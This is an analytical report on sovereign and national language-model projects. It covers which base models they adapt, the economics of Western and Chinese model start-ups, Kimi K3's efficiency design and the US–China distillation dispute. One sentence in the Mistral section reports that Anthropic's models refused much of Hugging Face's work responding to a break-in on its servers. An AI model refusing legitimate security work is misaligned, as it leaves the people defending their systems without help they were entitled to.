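AI Singapore first trained a small language model from scratch, then switched to adapting larger firms' models. The government's commitment of S$70 million to a national language-model programme in December 2023 would have allowed it to train another small model of its own. Instead, it chose to build on the general skills that larger firms had already spent billions developing, and to concentrate on South-East Asian languages. It moved from Meta's models to Google's, and in November 2025 it also added a version of SEA-LION built on Alibaba's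 Qwen3. In Indonesia, the companies GoTo and Indosat trained some SEA-LION models further to make Sahabat-AI. One version of Sahabat-AI therefore began as Meta's Llama, which AI Singapore trained on more regional languages before the Indonesian companies trained it on Indonesian, Javanese and Sundanese.

The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and G42 released K2 Think in September 2025 to show that careful further training could make a fairly small model reason well. Starting from Alibaba's Qwen let the researchers concentrate on that question. Cost was not the reason, since Abu Dhabi has plenty of money and chips. The choice was politically awkward because the UAE had just agreed to cut its AI ties with China, and consensusdrift notes that the country's flagship reasoning model, built on Alibaba's weights, appeared only months after the announcement of Stargate UAE.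 Adapting Qwen had been a quick way to start, but in January 2026 the university released a second version, built on a 70-billion-parameter model that it had trained from scratch.

### Which base models governments choose

Llama appears in 14 of the 25 projects that name a base model. Mistral's models and Google's Gemma tie for second place, followed by Alibaba's Qwen. Llama's lead comes mostly from past choices, since consensusdrift had already counted 14 uses in January. If the two counts are comparable, the number of projects using Llama did not grow in the first half of 2026.

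Most of the national projects that use Qwen adopted it in 2025 or later. Consensusdrift found that one new project chose it in each quarter of 2025, two in Thailand and one each in the UAE and Uganda. The only earlier case it lists is SEA-LION, which it dates to the project's launch in 2023. But SEA-LION did not use Qwen until late 2025, so probably no national project used Qwen before that year. Egypt had also adopted Qwen by mid-2026. The Chinese start-up 01.AI helped build Kazakhstan's national model, reportedly on a proprietary Chinese base model.

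Assuming one new project every three months, consensusdrift estimated that Chinese models could supply about a quarter of new national projects by the end of 2027. This is a guess from very few cases, and two or three governments choosing differently would change it completely.

Developers outside government projects have moved to Chinese models faster. Korean developers published 1,845 models on the sharing site Hugging Face between January and August 2026, and 46.8% of them used Alibaba's Qwen (Lee, 2026, *Nearly half of new Korean AI services based on Chinese foundation models*). American models accounted for 35.9% and Korean ones for only 14.9%, even though the state was paying for several Korean models at the time. Size is probably part of the reason, because few developers can afford to fine-tune a model with 500 billion parameters or more, while Alibaba publishes versions of Qwen that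 run on a single chip.

Licensing terms may also have discouraged developers. LG AI Research changed its terms when it released K-EXAONE 2.0 under an Apache licence on 31 July, but that was too late to affect the count by much.

### If Meta and Alibaba stop releasing weights

Meta had already become less open by 2026. It did not release the weights of its new Muse Spark model, which its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said was "not suitable for open sourcing" in its current form. Before Meta added safeguards, its tests had put the model's chemical and biological abilities in a high-risk category. In their September comparison, Kan and colleagues named Thinking Machines and Nvidia as the developers of the two best American open models, which supports the view that Meta has given up its lead.

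Since Qwen3-Max in September 2025, Alibaba has sold access to its largest models without publishing their weights. It still publishes the weights of others, including the Qwen3.5 model that SK Telecom compared with A.X K2. Consensusdrift reports that Alibaba, too, has signalled a more closed approach.

If either company stopped, existing models such as PLLuM and Latam-GPT would keep working but fall further behind newer models each year. Kan and colleagues imagine an organisation in 2028 that must run everything on its own machines and is still using a model from 2027 because nobody has released a better one. A ministry could still translate letters with such a model, but it would struggle to defend its networks against newer AI systems.

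Most projects could switch to another base model, as SEA-LION did, and keep their text collections and tests, which took the most local effort to produce. But they would have to repeat the training, since changes made to one model's weights don't carry over to another. Retraining a model the size of SEA-LION's third version is affordable, but retraining a 70-billion-parameter model could cost more than Latam-GPT's whole budget. Switching would therefore be hardest for projects that depend on one-off grants.

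Switching also requires an open model with acceptable terms. Google, Mistral, Nvidia and several Chinese start-ups still publish weights, but some licences are getting stricter. Kan and colleagues give the example of Kimi K3, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot. Companies that earn more than $20 million a year from selling access to models need a separate agreement to offer it.

National models trained from scratch could fill part of the gap. Apertus, A.X K1 and K-EXAONE 2.0 all have Apache licences, so Poland or Chile could already legally build on them. Apertus is the most practical of the three for a small team, because it comes in a version with 8 billion parameters and covers more than a thousand languages. But its 2025 release would need regular successors, and Switzerland would have to keep paying for models used mostly abroad.

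## Which start-ups outside China still train their own models?

A start-up has to persuade someone to pay for each new model, often before the last one has earned back its cost, whereas a public university can keep publishing models for as long as its government funds them. Outside China, some start-ups sell to organisations that want control of their data, some raise billions on their founders' reputations, and a few manage on very small budgets. Others, including several well-funded ones, have stopped training their own models.

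| Developer | Funding | Annual revenue | Recent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, France | €3 billion in September 2026, at a value of over €21 billion | Over $400 million (February 2026) | Large 4, October 2026 |
| Cohere, Canada | Up to C$7 billion in October 2026, at C$35.7 billion | Perhaps $400 million (September 2026) | Command series |
| Safe Superintelligence, US | $2 billion in April 2025, at $32 billion | None known | None by the end of 2025 |
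| Thinking Machines, US | $2 billion in July 2025, at $12 billion | Not published | An open-weight model, 2026 |
| Reflection AI, US | $2 billion in October 2025, at $8 billion | Not published | Beam, October 2026 |
| Allen Institute for AI, US | $152 million from a US science agency and Nvidia in August 2025 | Non-profit | Olmo 3, November 2025 |
| Arcee, US | About $50 million in total by January 2026 | Not published | Trinity Large, January 2026 |
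| Prime Intellect, US | Over $20 million in total by early 2025 | Not published | INTELLECT-3, November 2025 |

### Selling control: Mistral and Cohere

Mistral gives away the weights of many of its models and earns money by renting out computing power, running its models for customers and training custom versions on their data. This lets a bank or a ministry use AI without sending its documents to an American company. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* reports more than 125 large business customers, including Airbus and HSBC.

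Samsung led Mistral's September funding round, and the Scaleup Europe Fund was one of the co-leaders. *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the fund as the European Commission's, though the private firm EQT manages it. Luxembourg also invested, so some of Mistral's funding is now public.

Mistral trained Large 4 from scratch on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips in its own data centres. The model has a trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. Training took roughly two months (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). That comes to about 5.5 million chip-hours, which would cost $50 million to $70 million at autumn 2026 rental prices for B200s, a similar chip. If Mistral's chips worked as fast as SK Telecom's, the run used about 10²⁵ FLOP, five times as much as A.X K1 and a fiftieth as much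 as Grok 4. Mistral can pay for a run of this size out of a year's revenue. At the same prices, a run the size of Grok 4's would use up most of the €3 billion Mistral has just raised.

Mistral's customers get a weaker model than the largest firms could sell them. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Large 4 scored 41% on a test of coding agents, while Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Some customers accept the weaker model because they are afraid of losing access to the better one. In June 2026 an American export-control directive forced Anthropic to suspend two of its models for nearly three weeks. Pierre Stock, a vice-president at Mistral, told Nolan that "business continuity" was the top request from regulated industries.

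Chinese open-weight models offer the same protection, often for less. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found that the preview version of Mistral's Large 4 cost more than four times as much per task as open models of similar ability. When Hugging Face was dealing with a break-in on its servers in July, before Large 4 existed, Anthropic's models refused much of the work, and the team switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Mistral therefore needs customers who distrust Chinese models as well as American suppliers, and Stock questioned whether companies can trust the Chinese models.

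Cohere makes a similar pitch but concentrates on installing its models inside the customer's own systems. The investment research firm Sacra estimates that such private deployments bring in about 85% of Cohere's revenue. Cohere designs its models for this use, and Command A, released in March 2025, needs only two chips to run.

Cohere publishes growth rates more readily than totals. *'Frontier fatalism'* (Dina, 2026) reports that its annual recurring revenue grew by more than 165% in the year to September 2026. Sacra's *Cohere at $150M ARR* puts the figure near the start of that period at $150 million, so it has probably reached about $400 million. The number of customers rose 20-fold to 300, which implies about 15 a year earlier. Revenue grew far more slowly, so either most of the new customers pay much less than the old ones or Cohere has changed what it counts as a customer.

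### What Canada is buying

*Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere* (Rieger, 2026) quotes Prime Minister Mark Carney as saying that the investment is on a "commercial basis", meaning that Canada hopes to make money as a private investor would.

The price is high compared with Cohere's previous large round, which valued the company at $6.8 billion, according to PSP Investments' *Cohere raises $500M at $6.8B valuation*. Dina cites a Bloomberg figure of $20.5 billion for the new round, before up to $5 billion of new money. The two sums total about C$35.7 billion, so Cohere's headline valuation holds only if it sells the whole round. If Canada invests the full C$1.6 billion on those terms, it will own about 4.5% of the company, close to the share that state investors bought in DeepSeek the same month. Cohere would not tell Bloomberg how much of the target investors had already committed,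 although its finance chief said the first stage included "most of it".

Besides the conditions on jobs, headquarters and computing, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney's announcement commits Cohere to research partnerships in Canada and continued work with the Canadian AI Safety Institute. None of the listed commitments requires Cohere to keep training its own models, so it could meet them all even if it became a company that installed other developers' models. That would defeat much of the investment's purpose, since Carney justified it by the need to "build, adopt, and govern AI on our own terms".

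Cohere seems to intend to keep training its own models. According to Trinh (2026), *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI*, it plans to spend $4 billion on research and infrastructure by the end of 2031. If that figure is in Canadian dollars, as the others in the article appear to be, it comes to around US$570 million a year, which is probably more than Cohere's revenue. The company will need to keep growing quickly or ask its investors for more money.

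A British start-up, Cosine, hopes to follow the same path with far less money. It plans to train a model called Lumen Sovereign on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer, and has signed memoranda with BT, HSBC, BAE Systems and other large companies to help design it, according to *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model* (Constantin, 2026). However, the memoranda are not purchase orders, and HSBC is already a Mistral customer.

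### Laboratories funded on their founders' reputations

Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines and Reflection AI each raised $2 billion in 2025, when they had little or nothing to sell. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, planning to release no product until the company had built a safe AI system more capable than people. Investors can reasonably back such a company even if they expect it to fail, because the return would be enormous if it succeeded. They may also get their money back if a larger firm wants the staff.

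The same staff can also leave. Meta reportedly tried to buy Safe Superintelligence in 2025, and when Sutskever refused, it hired the company's chief executive, Daniel Gross. Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, lost one co-founder to Meta in October 2025 and two more to OpenAI the following January.

Thinking Machines started earning money before it had a model of its own. Its first product, Tinker, lets customers fine-tune other developers' open-weight models on the company's computers. It has since trained the highly rated open model that Kan and colleagues singled out. Losing staff didn't stop this work, though it might have slowed it.

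Reflection AI, whose founders came from DeepMind, raised its $2 billion to build an American alternative to the Chinese open models. It announced its Beam model a year later, on 5 October 2026. According to Franzen, Reflection reported a score of 44.4% for Beam on DeepSWE, a test of long software tasks, compared with 61% for the Chinese model GLM-5.3. The next day Mistral announced a score of 62% for Large 4. One or two billion dollars is enough to start competing, but Reflection's first result suggests that catching up takes more than a year.

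Some of the newest laboratories focus on kinds of AI other than language models. Yann LeCun, who left Meta at the end of 2025, raised about $1 billion in March 2026 for AMI Labs in Paris, which works on systems that learn how the physical world behaves. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the game of Go, raised a similar sum for Ineffable Intelligence in London, which focuses on learning by trial and error. Both founders doubt that larger language models are the best way forward, and they avoid competing directly with companies that have a hundred times their budget.

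### Open developers with small budgets

The Allen Institute for AI is a non-profit laboratory in Seattle that Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014. It publishes its training data, its code and versions of each model from partway through training, so other researchers can study how a model learns. The institute trained the larger version of Olmo 3, which has 32 billion parameters, on nearly 6 trillion tokens. The training took about 10²⁴ FLOP, half of A.X K1's total, and would cost around $4 million at SK Telecom's training speed and the November 2026 price of Nvidia's H100. The institute doesn't need to sell the model, but it depends on donors and grants.

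Arcee's business used to be fine-tuning other developers' models for companies. It decided to train its own partly because American customers were uneasy about the Chinese models that had become the best ones to fine-tune. With about 30 employees, it trained Trinity Large on 17 trillion tokens using 2,048 Nvidia chips for about a month. The model has 400 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion for each token, so training took about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Arcee put the cost at $20 million, including salaries, data and the smaller models it built along the way. That was about two-fifths of all the money it had raised, so Trinity Large was a much bigger financial risk for Arcee than Large 4 was for Mistral.

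Prime Intellect supplied the chips for that run. The company rents out computing power and sells training tools, and it partly uses its own models to advertise them. The models need to be good enough to attract customers, but they don't need to earn money directly. The company also doesn't pre-train every model it releases. It didn't pre-train INTELLECT-3, for example.

### How a licence-and-hire deal works

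Three well-known American start-ups stopped competing to build general models in 2024. In each case a large firm hired the founders and much of the research team, and paid the start-up for a licence to its technology. None of the three start-ups went bankrupt or was sold.

Inflection raised $1.3 billion in June 2023, mainly to build a friendly chatbot called Pi. In March 2024, Microsoft hired two of its three founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, along with most of its roughly 70 employees. Microsoft reportedly paid $620 million for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's models and another $30 million for a promise not to sue over the hiring. Inflection used the payment to compensate its investors, who reportedly got back slightly more than they had put in. The remaining company appointed a new chief executive, Sean White, and turned to adapting AI for businesses. By November 2024,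 White said the company no longer competed to build the most capable models.

| | Inflection | Adept | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring firm | Microsoft | Amazon | Google |
| Date | March 2024 | June 2024 | August 2024 |
| Product | Chatbot for conversation | Software that operates other programs | Chatbots that play characters |
| Raised before the deal | About $1.5 billion | About $415 million | About $190 million |
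| Reported payment | $650 million | Investors roughly recovered their money | $2.7 billion |
| Who left | Most employees | Most of the technical team | Two founders and about 30 of 130 employees |

This structure suits the buyer because no shares change hands. American law requires companies to notify the authorities before large purchases of shares or assets, but hiring people doesn't count, and a licence usually doesn't if the seller can still license the same technology to others. A deal can therefore close in days, and the buyer doesn't take on the start-up's debts or lawsuits. Employees who stay behind can do badly because they own shares in a company that has just lost its best-known researchers.

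Founders had good reasons to accept. Adept said that training its own general models would have diverted much of its attention to raising money. Character.AI said it would make more use of other developers' models, and later stopped training large models itself. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had left Google because it would not release their chatbot. When they returned, they again had more computing power than any start-up could buy.

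### What regulators concluded

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority gave the fullest answer in September 2024. It decided that Microsoft's deal with Inflection counted as a merger because Microsoft had acquired a team and its know-how, which together made up a working business. It cleared the deal because Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had very few British users and Inflection was not a strong enough competitor for its loss to harm customers much.

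Germany's competition authority also concluded that such a deal could be a merger, but found that Inflection did too little business in Germany for the authority to have jurisdiction. Seven EU countries had asked the European Commission to investigate. They withdrew their requests after the EU's highest court ruled, in an unrelated case, that the Commission could not review mergers that the countries had no power to review themselves. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission looked into the Microsoft and Amazon deals, and the Justice Department reportedly looked into Google's. By the end of 2025, neither agency had publicly challenged any of the three.

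Regulators have rejected the argument that a deal escapes merger law because nobody buys any shares, but they have not blocked such a deal. The British decision depends on whether a start-up should be judged by its current sales or by what its staff might have built. Inflection had a tiny market share, but so does almost any young laboratory, so a test of current sales would clear nearly every deal of this kind. But blocking the deal would not have kept Inflection competing, because its staff could have resigned anyway and investors might have refused to pay for the next training run.

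### How Aleph Alpha gave up general models

Aleph Alpha declined more slowly. The Heidelberg company was Germany's best-known model developer, and in November 2023 it announced more than $500 million in funding. Much of that was research money and promised orders, and only about €110 million was reportedly equity. Its revenue for the year was under €1 million, according to 中财网's *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026).

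In 2024 Aleph Alpha changed direction and began selling PhariaAI, software that helps companies and public offices use AI models, including other developers'. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, said that having a European language model was not enough of a business. By then anybody could download good models from Meta or Mistral, so customers had little reason to pay for a model just because it was German. The company kept a research team, which released a few small models.

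On 16 September 2026 Aleph Alpha signed a final agreement to merge with Cohere. The combined company will keep Cohere's name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin and a research office in Heidelberg, according to *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (Soltys, 2026). The deal still needed regulators' approval at signing, and in late October Rieger described it as in its "final steps".

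Cohere gets access to German public agencies and a rich backer. The Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl and had invested in Aleph Alpha, is putting €500 million into Cohere and will supply computing power through its cloud business. It is also building a data centre in Germany with room for 100,000 AI chips. Canada has therefore invested in a company with a second base in Berlin, which may help Cohere sell to European governments but makes "Canadian-made AI" a slightly less accurate description.

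### Why some developers lasted

Mistral and Cohere most obviously share customers who want a local supplier. The French armed forces use Mistral, for example, and Cohere works with Canadian banks. Aleph Alpha had the same kind of customers, including a German state government, but they paid it very little. Government goodwill doesn't help a developer much unless it leads to large contracts. Mistral's revenue could cover several training runs like Large 4's, while Aleph Alpha's 2023 revenue would have covered less than a tenth of the cost of training A.X K1.

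Lower costs help too. In 2024 Canada promised Cohere C$240 million towards computing, before the government considered buying a stake in the company, and Sacra notes that researchers in Toronto cost 30% to 40% less than those around San Francisco. But Inflection had no convincing way to make money from Pi, even though it had Microsoft and Nvidia as investors and was building a cluster of 22,000 H100 chips, far more than Mistral used for Large 4 three years later.

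A narrow product is a weaker explanation. Cohere has done well by ignoring consumers, but Adept and Character.AI also had narrow products, and Character.AI's was popular, with around 20 million monthly users. A specialised product can even make training less necessary. Character.AI's users wanted entertaining characters, and once free models were good enough to play them, the company could stop paying for its own. Cohere could also be tempted to stop training models if its customers care more about where a model runs than about who trained it.

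Patient backers keep the Allen Institute and Safe Superintelligence going, since neither has much to sell. The Schwarz Group also stayed with Aleph Alpha for years after its models fell behind, but it let the company give up building them. Investors who want a profit or a useful service will not necessarily insist on pre-training, and Canada's conditions also leave Cohere free to stop.

Timing probably explains much of the rest. Inflection, Adept and Character.AI made their deals within five months in 2024, when training costs were rising quickly and few businesses were paying for AI. Mistral and Cohere raised their largest rounds in the autumn of 2026, a few months after the suspension of Anthropic's models gave customers a reason to want another supplier. If Inflection had been able to wait two years, it might have found buyers for the models it could not sell in 2024. With so few companies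 to compare, it is hard to separate strategy from luck, and several of the survivors have not yet shown that they can cover their costs.

### How many still pre-train

Nobody appears to have published a reliable count of start-ups outside China that still pre-train language models. Companies don't always disclose whether they started from another developer's weights, and the total depends on whether it includes models of a few billion parameters, which cost little to train.

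At least nine start-ups outside China have released general language models in 2025 or 2026 that they trained from scratch. Six of them are Mistral, Cohere, Arcee, South Korea's Upstage and Motif, and India's Sarvam. The other three, the American start-ups Liquid AI, Essential AI and Zyphra, trained smaller models. The count excludes Reflection and Thinking Machines, which probably belong on the list, and non-profits such as the Allen Institute. The true number could easily be two or three times as high, but very few of these companies have trained anything as large as Large 4.

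## How did Chinese start-ups become leading suppliers of open-weight models?

In July 2026 Moonshot AI, a three-year-old start-up in Beijing, released the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as Mistral's Large 4. It scored 57.1 on the Artificial Analysis index, the highest of any open-weight model at the time. The second-highest score, 51.1, belonged to a model from Z.ai, another Beijing start-up, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. American companies such as Meta pioneered the release of weights, but Woodward and Rogoyski write that Chinese companies now lead it. Alibaba is one of them, and Korean developers adapt its Qwen models more than any others. But start-ups with far less money than Alibaba have released the largest open models.

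### Who kept training and who stopped

The five start-ups that matter most are DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. Liang Wenfeng, who runs the hedge fund High-Flyer, started DeepSeek in Hangzhou. Yang Zhilin, who studied AI at Carnegie Mellon University, founded Moonshot. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai under the name Zhipu, and the company paid for GLM-130B, one of the early Chinese models. MiniMax and StepFun are both in Shanghai. Yan Junjie founded MiniMax after working at the facial-recognition company SenseTime, and Jiang Daxin founded StepFun after working at Microsoft.

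| Company | Founded | Funding or listing | Recent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 2023 | Nearly $16 billion in October 2026, at about $92 billion | V4.1 Flash |
| Moonshot | 2023 | Valued at $50 billion in September 2026, has filed to list in Hong Kong | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Z.ai | 2019 | Listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, worth $66 billion by September | GLM-5.3 |
| MiniMax | 2021 | Listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 | MiniMax-M3 |
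| StepFun | 2023 | Over 5 billion yuan (about $700 million) in January 2026 | Step 3.5 Flash |

Moonshot hopes to raise about $3 billion from its listing (China Money Network, *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise*, 2026), which it is targeting for early 2027 (Euronews, *Moonshot AI eyes Hong Kong IPO in early 2027*, 2026). Its annual recurring revenue was $300 million in July (China Money Network, *China’s Moonshot AI Prepares for $30 Billion IPO in Hong Kong*, 2026). A $50 billion valuation is about 170 times that revenue. Investors are betting on much faster growth at Moonshot than at Mistral, whose September valuation was roughly 60 times its February revenue.

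The newest models are improving without getting bigger. *JFinBench* (2026), a test based on Japanese financial exams, found that Moonshot's K3.1 Pro scored 3.5 points higher than K3 with the same number of parameters, because the company had trained it further. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash beat Mistral's Large 4 with about half as many parameters.

Chinese newspapers used to group all of these companies except DeepSeek with Baichuan and 01.AI as the "six AI tigers". Baichuan and 01.AI have since stopped competing to build general models. Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google in China, founded 01.AI in 2023. By early 2025 it had given up training very large models, and part of its training team had moved to a joint laboratory with Alibaba. 01.AI began installing other developers' models for businesses, starting with DeepSeek's. Baichuan turned to medicine, although it had raised 5 billion yuan in 2024,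 partly from government funds in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. DeepSeek's R1 probably hurt both companies, since few customers would pay for a general model that was worse than a free one.

### Why they release the weights

Most of the surviving start-ups had not planned to release the weights of their best models. In 2024 Moonshot spent heavily on advertising its Kimi chatbot, competing with ByteDance, which had far more money and already owned some of China's most popular apps. DeepSeek then showed a cheaper way to become known. Within weeks of R1's release in January 2025, Tencent and Baidu had added the model to their products, so DeepSeek reached their users without buying adverts. Moonshot cut its advertising and in July 2025 released the weights of Kimi K2, its first trillion-parameter model. Yan Junjie of MiniMax had already told the Chinese outlet LatePost that the company should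 have released weights from the start.

The companies' official explanations reveal little. Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), gives the aims as helping research and speeding up the "broader deployment and adoption of frontier intelligence". A Moonshot engineer, Justin Wong, was more candid in a blog post after K2's release. He wrote that the company wanted to build a reputation, that K2 would have attracted far less attention as a closed service, and that within a day outside programmers had started improving the software used to run it. He also argued that publishing weights forces a company to be honest, because anybody can check whether the model works as advertised.

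Liang gave a different reason in a 2024 interview with 36Kr, another Chinese outlet. He said open release was more about culture than business, and that engineers feel a sense of achievement when others build on their work, which helps a company attract talent. He also thought that keeping a model secret would protect a company only briefly. His hedge fund was funding DeepSeek, which made this position easier to take, but DeepSeek did hire well even though ByteDance could have matched its salaries.

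Releasing weights also helps with foreign customers who don't trust a Chinese service, since they can run the model themselves and send nothing to China. Prime Intellect built INTELLECT-3 on a Zhipu model, and Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers now base products on Chinese open models. Local hosting doesn't remove every worry. In *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, James Landay of Stanford told Scientific American that outsiders can't fully examine how such models were made, so organisations should be cautious about adopting them.

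A shortage of chips makes the strategy even more attractive. Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled K3 because it lacked the computing power to serve them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that other companies can host a model once its weights are public, so the developer benefits from chips it could not have bought.

Chinese officials also favour open releases. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing", and Beijing's city government publicised K3 in *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). This encouragement may help sustain the practice, but it can't have started it, because Alibaba and DeepSeek had been releasing weights since 2023, two years before the central government's main AI plan endorsed doing so.

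### How they earn money from a free model

Anyone can download K3, but few have the hardware to run it. The file is 1.56 terabytes, and Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends using at least 64 linked AI chips. Most customers will therefore pay someone to run the model for them, and Moonshot sells subscriptions, a programming tool, a business version and API access.

Moonshot's API for K3 costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Recently processed input, such as program files sent again with each request, costs 30 cents per million tokens. Moonshot says this covers more than 90% of the input in programming work, which would bring the average input price below 60 cents. R1 became famous partly for its low price, but *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) describes K3 as "not priced as a discount substitute".

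On the day K3 was released, seven providers were already offering it through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own prices (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). The licence may partly explain why most did not undercut Moonshot, as free weights should allow. K2's licence only required very large commercial users to display the model's name. K3's also requires a separate agreement with companies that sell access to models and have group revenue above $20 million a year. According to China Money Network, Moonshot has been discussing revenue-sharing with Microsoft, Amazon and Google. All three are far above the limit, so the licence gives Moonshot something to bargain with. Willison gives the company credit for calling K3 "open weight" and never "open source".

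Z.ai and MiniMax, the two listed companies, published detailed accounts before they went public. In 2024 Z.ai got about 85% of its revenue from installing models on customers' computers, mostly for Chinese businesses and public bodies. MiniMax earned most of its money from consumer apps, including one for chatting with invented characters. More than 70% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2025 came from outside mainland China. Neither company earned enough to cover its research spending. Z.ai's revenue in 2024 was about 312 million yuan ($43 million), and it spent roughly seven times as much on research and development.

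DeepSeek also sells API access, but its founder, Liang, seems to care less about profit than most founders. In May 2026 he repeatedly told investors that he was still pursuing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*).

### How Kimi K3 saves computing power

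The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, so Chinese developers have a strong reason to get more out of each chip. K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, like A.X K1. Each of its expert layers has 896 experts, and the router picks 16 for each token. Two more experts process every token, so the others don't all have to learn the same common skills. At any time, 104 billion of the model's 2.8 trillion parameters are active, or under 4%.

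K3 needs about 6 × 10²³ FLOP of training per trillion tokens, by the six-times rule. K2 was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. If Moonshot used the same amount for K3, pre-training took about 10²⁵ FLOP, close to the estimate for Mistral's Large 4. Moonshot probably used more text for such a large model, but K3 is still likely to have used far less compute than the biggest American runs.

With so many experts spread over so many chips, the chips can easily spend more time exchanging data than calculating. Moonshot therefore compresses the numbers that describe each token to half their usual length before sending them to the chosen experts. It also has to keep the experts equally busy, because every chip must wait for the slowest one. Earlier models lowered an overused expert's score in small fixed steps. With nearly a thousand experts, that method either corrects too slowly or overshoots. Moonshot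 instead uses the scores from one batch of text to calculate how much to adjust each expert's score so that the expert gets its share of the next batch.

The other big saving is in attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to earlier ones. In the standard design, every layer stores a record of every earlier token and compares each new token with all of them, so memory and work grow with the length of the text. Most of K3's layers instead use a method called Kimi Delta Attention, which replaces the growing record with tables of a fixed size. For each new token, the model fades the old contents of a table, erases whatever the new token replaces, and writes in the new information. In these layers, processing a token takes the same amount of work at the start of a document as it does after a million tokens.

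A table of fixed size can't hold the exact wording of a long document, so 24 of K3's 93 layers keep full attention. Based on codepointer's comparison with a version that uses full attention in every layer, K3 needs about 29 gigabytes of memory to keep track of a million tokens, instead of about 112. K3 uses slightly more memory than that version for requests shorter than about 2,900 tokens, so the design mainly helps with long jobs such as programming, which Moonshot wants to sell.

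Moonshot says that these changes and better training data make K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning computing into ability. An outsider could confirm this only by training both designs at several sizes, which would be expensive. Moonshot also says that, late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's work on speeding up its chip software.

Some of the design came from DeepSeek. The 24 full-attention layers use DeepSeek-V2's method of compressing stored records, and the idea of experts that process every token also came from DeepSeek. Moonshot has in turn published much of its own code. Chinese start-ups can therefore build on one another's experiments without repeating them, which helps companies that are short of chips.

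### What the state provides

Local governments help pay for computing. In July 2025 Shanghai, where MiniMax and StepFun are based, announced vouchers worth 1 billion yuan, with 600 million ($84 million) for renting computing power and the rest for using models and buying data. These sums are useful to a young company but small compared with what the leaders raise. Moonshot alone raised more than $2 billion in May 2026. Some inland provinces have also cut electricity prices for data centres that use Chinese chips.

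State investment is now much larger than the vouchers. The state-owned telecom operator China Mobile joined Moonshot's May round, and Yicai Global lists it and China Telecom among the investors in DeepSeek's much larger October round. Shanghai city funds have backed StepFun. In March 2025, Z.ai raised 1.8 billion yuan ($250 million) from state investors in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu.

Investment on this scale gives officials influence, but the evidence that they direct the companies is mixed. The evidence is strongest on ownership, chips and content. Moonshot had to replace its overseas holding company with a Chinese one to satisfy regulators before it could file for its listing. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei chips, and that the company went back to Nvidia chips after repeated failures. Chinese rules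 also require companies to register public chatbots and test them for forbidden political content.

Nobody appears to have shown that officials order companies to publish weights or tell them which models to build. Alibaba has stopped releasing its largest models openly despite Xi's support for openness, and Baichuan left the field even though three city governments were among its investors.

### The distillation dispute

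On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies (the NSA, the FBI and CISA) accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. In February Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

China's commerce ministry replied the next day that distillation is a neutral technique that developers use worldwide, including in the United States, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The foreign ministry also rejected the claims, according to the title of Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026).

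The ministry is right that distillation is common, and it isn't illegal in itself, but that doesn't excuse breaking American companies' terms of use or getting the outputs through fake accounts. Chinese officials seem to accept part of this distinction. At a July meeting in Chengdu, they told American officials they were open to acting on intellectual-property theft but promised nothing specific, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs* (2026).

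Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for an Alibaba model. In 2025 Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. In the government documents, officials encourage distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, as a way to make AI cheap enough for factories, but they don't tell companies to use American models.

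The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. An American official told Reuters that the US government sees it as the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and each side has an interest in having its own account believed.

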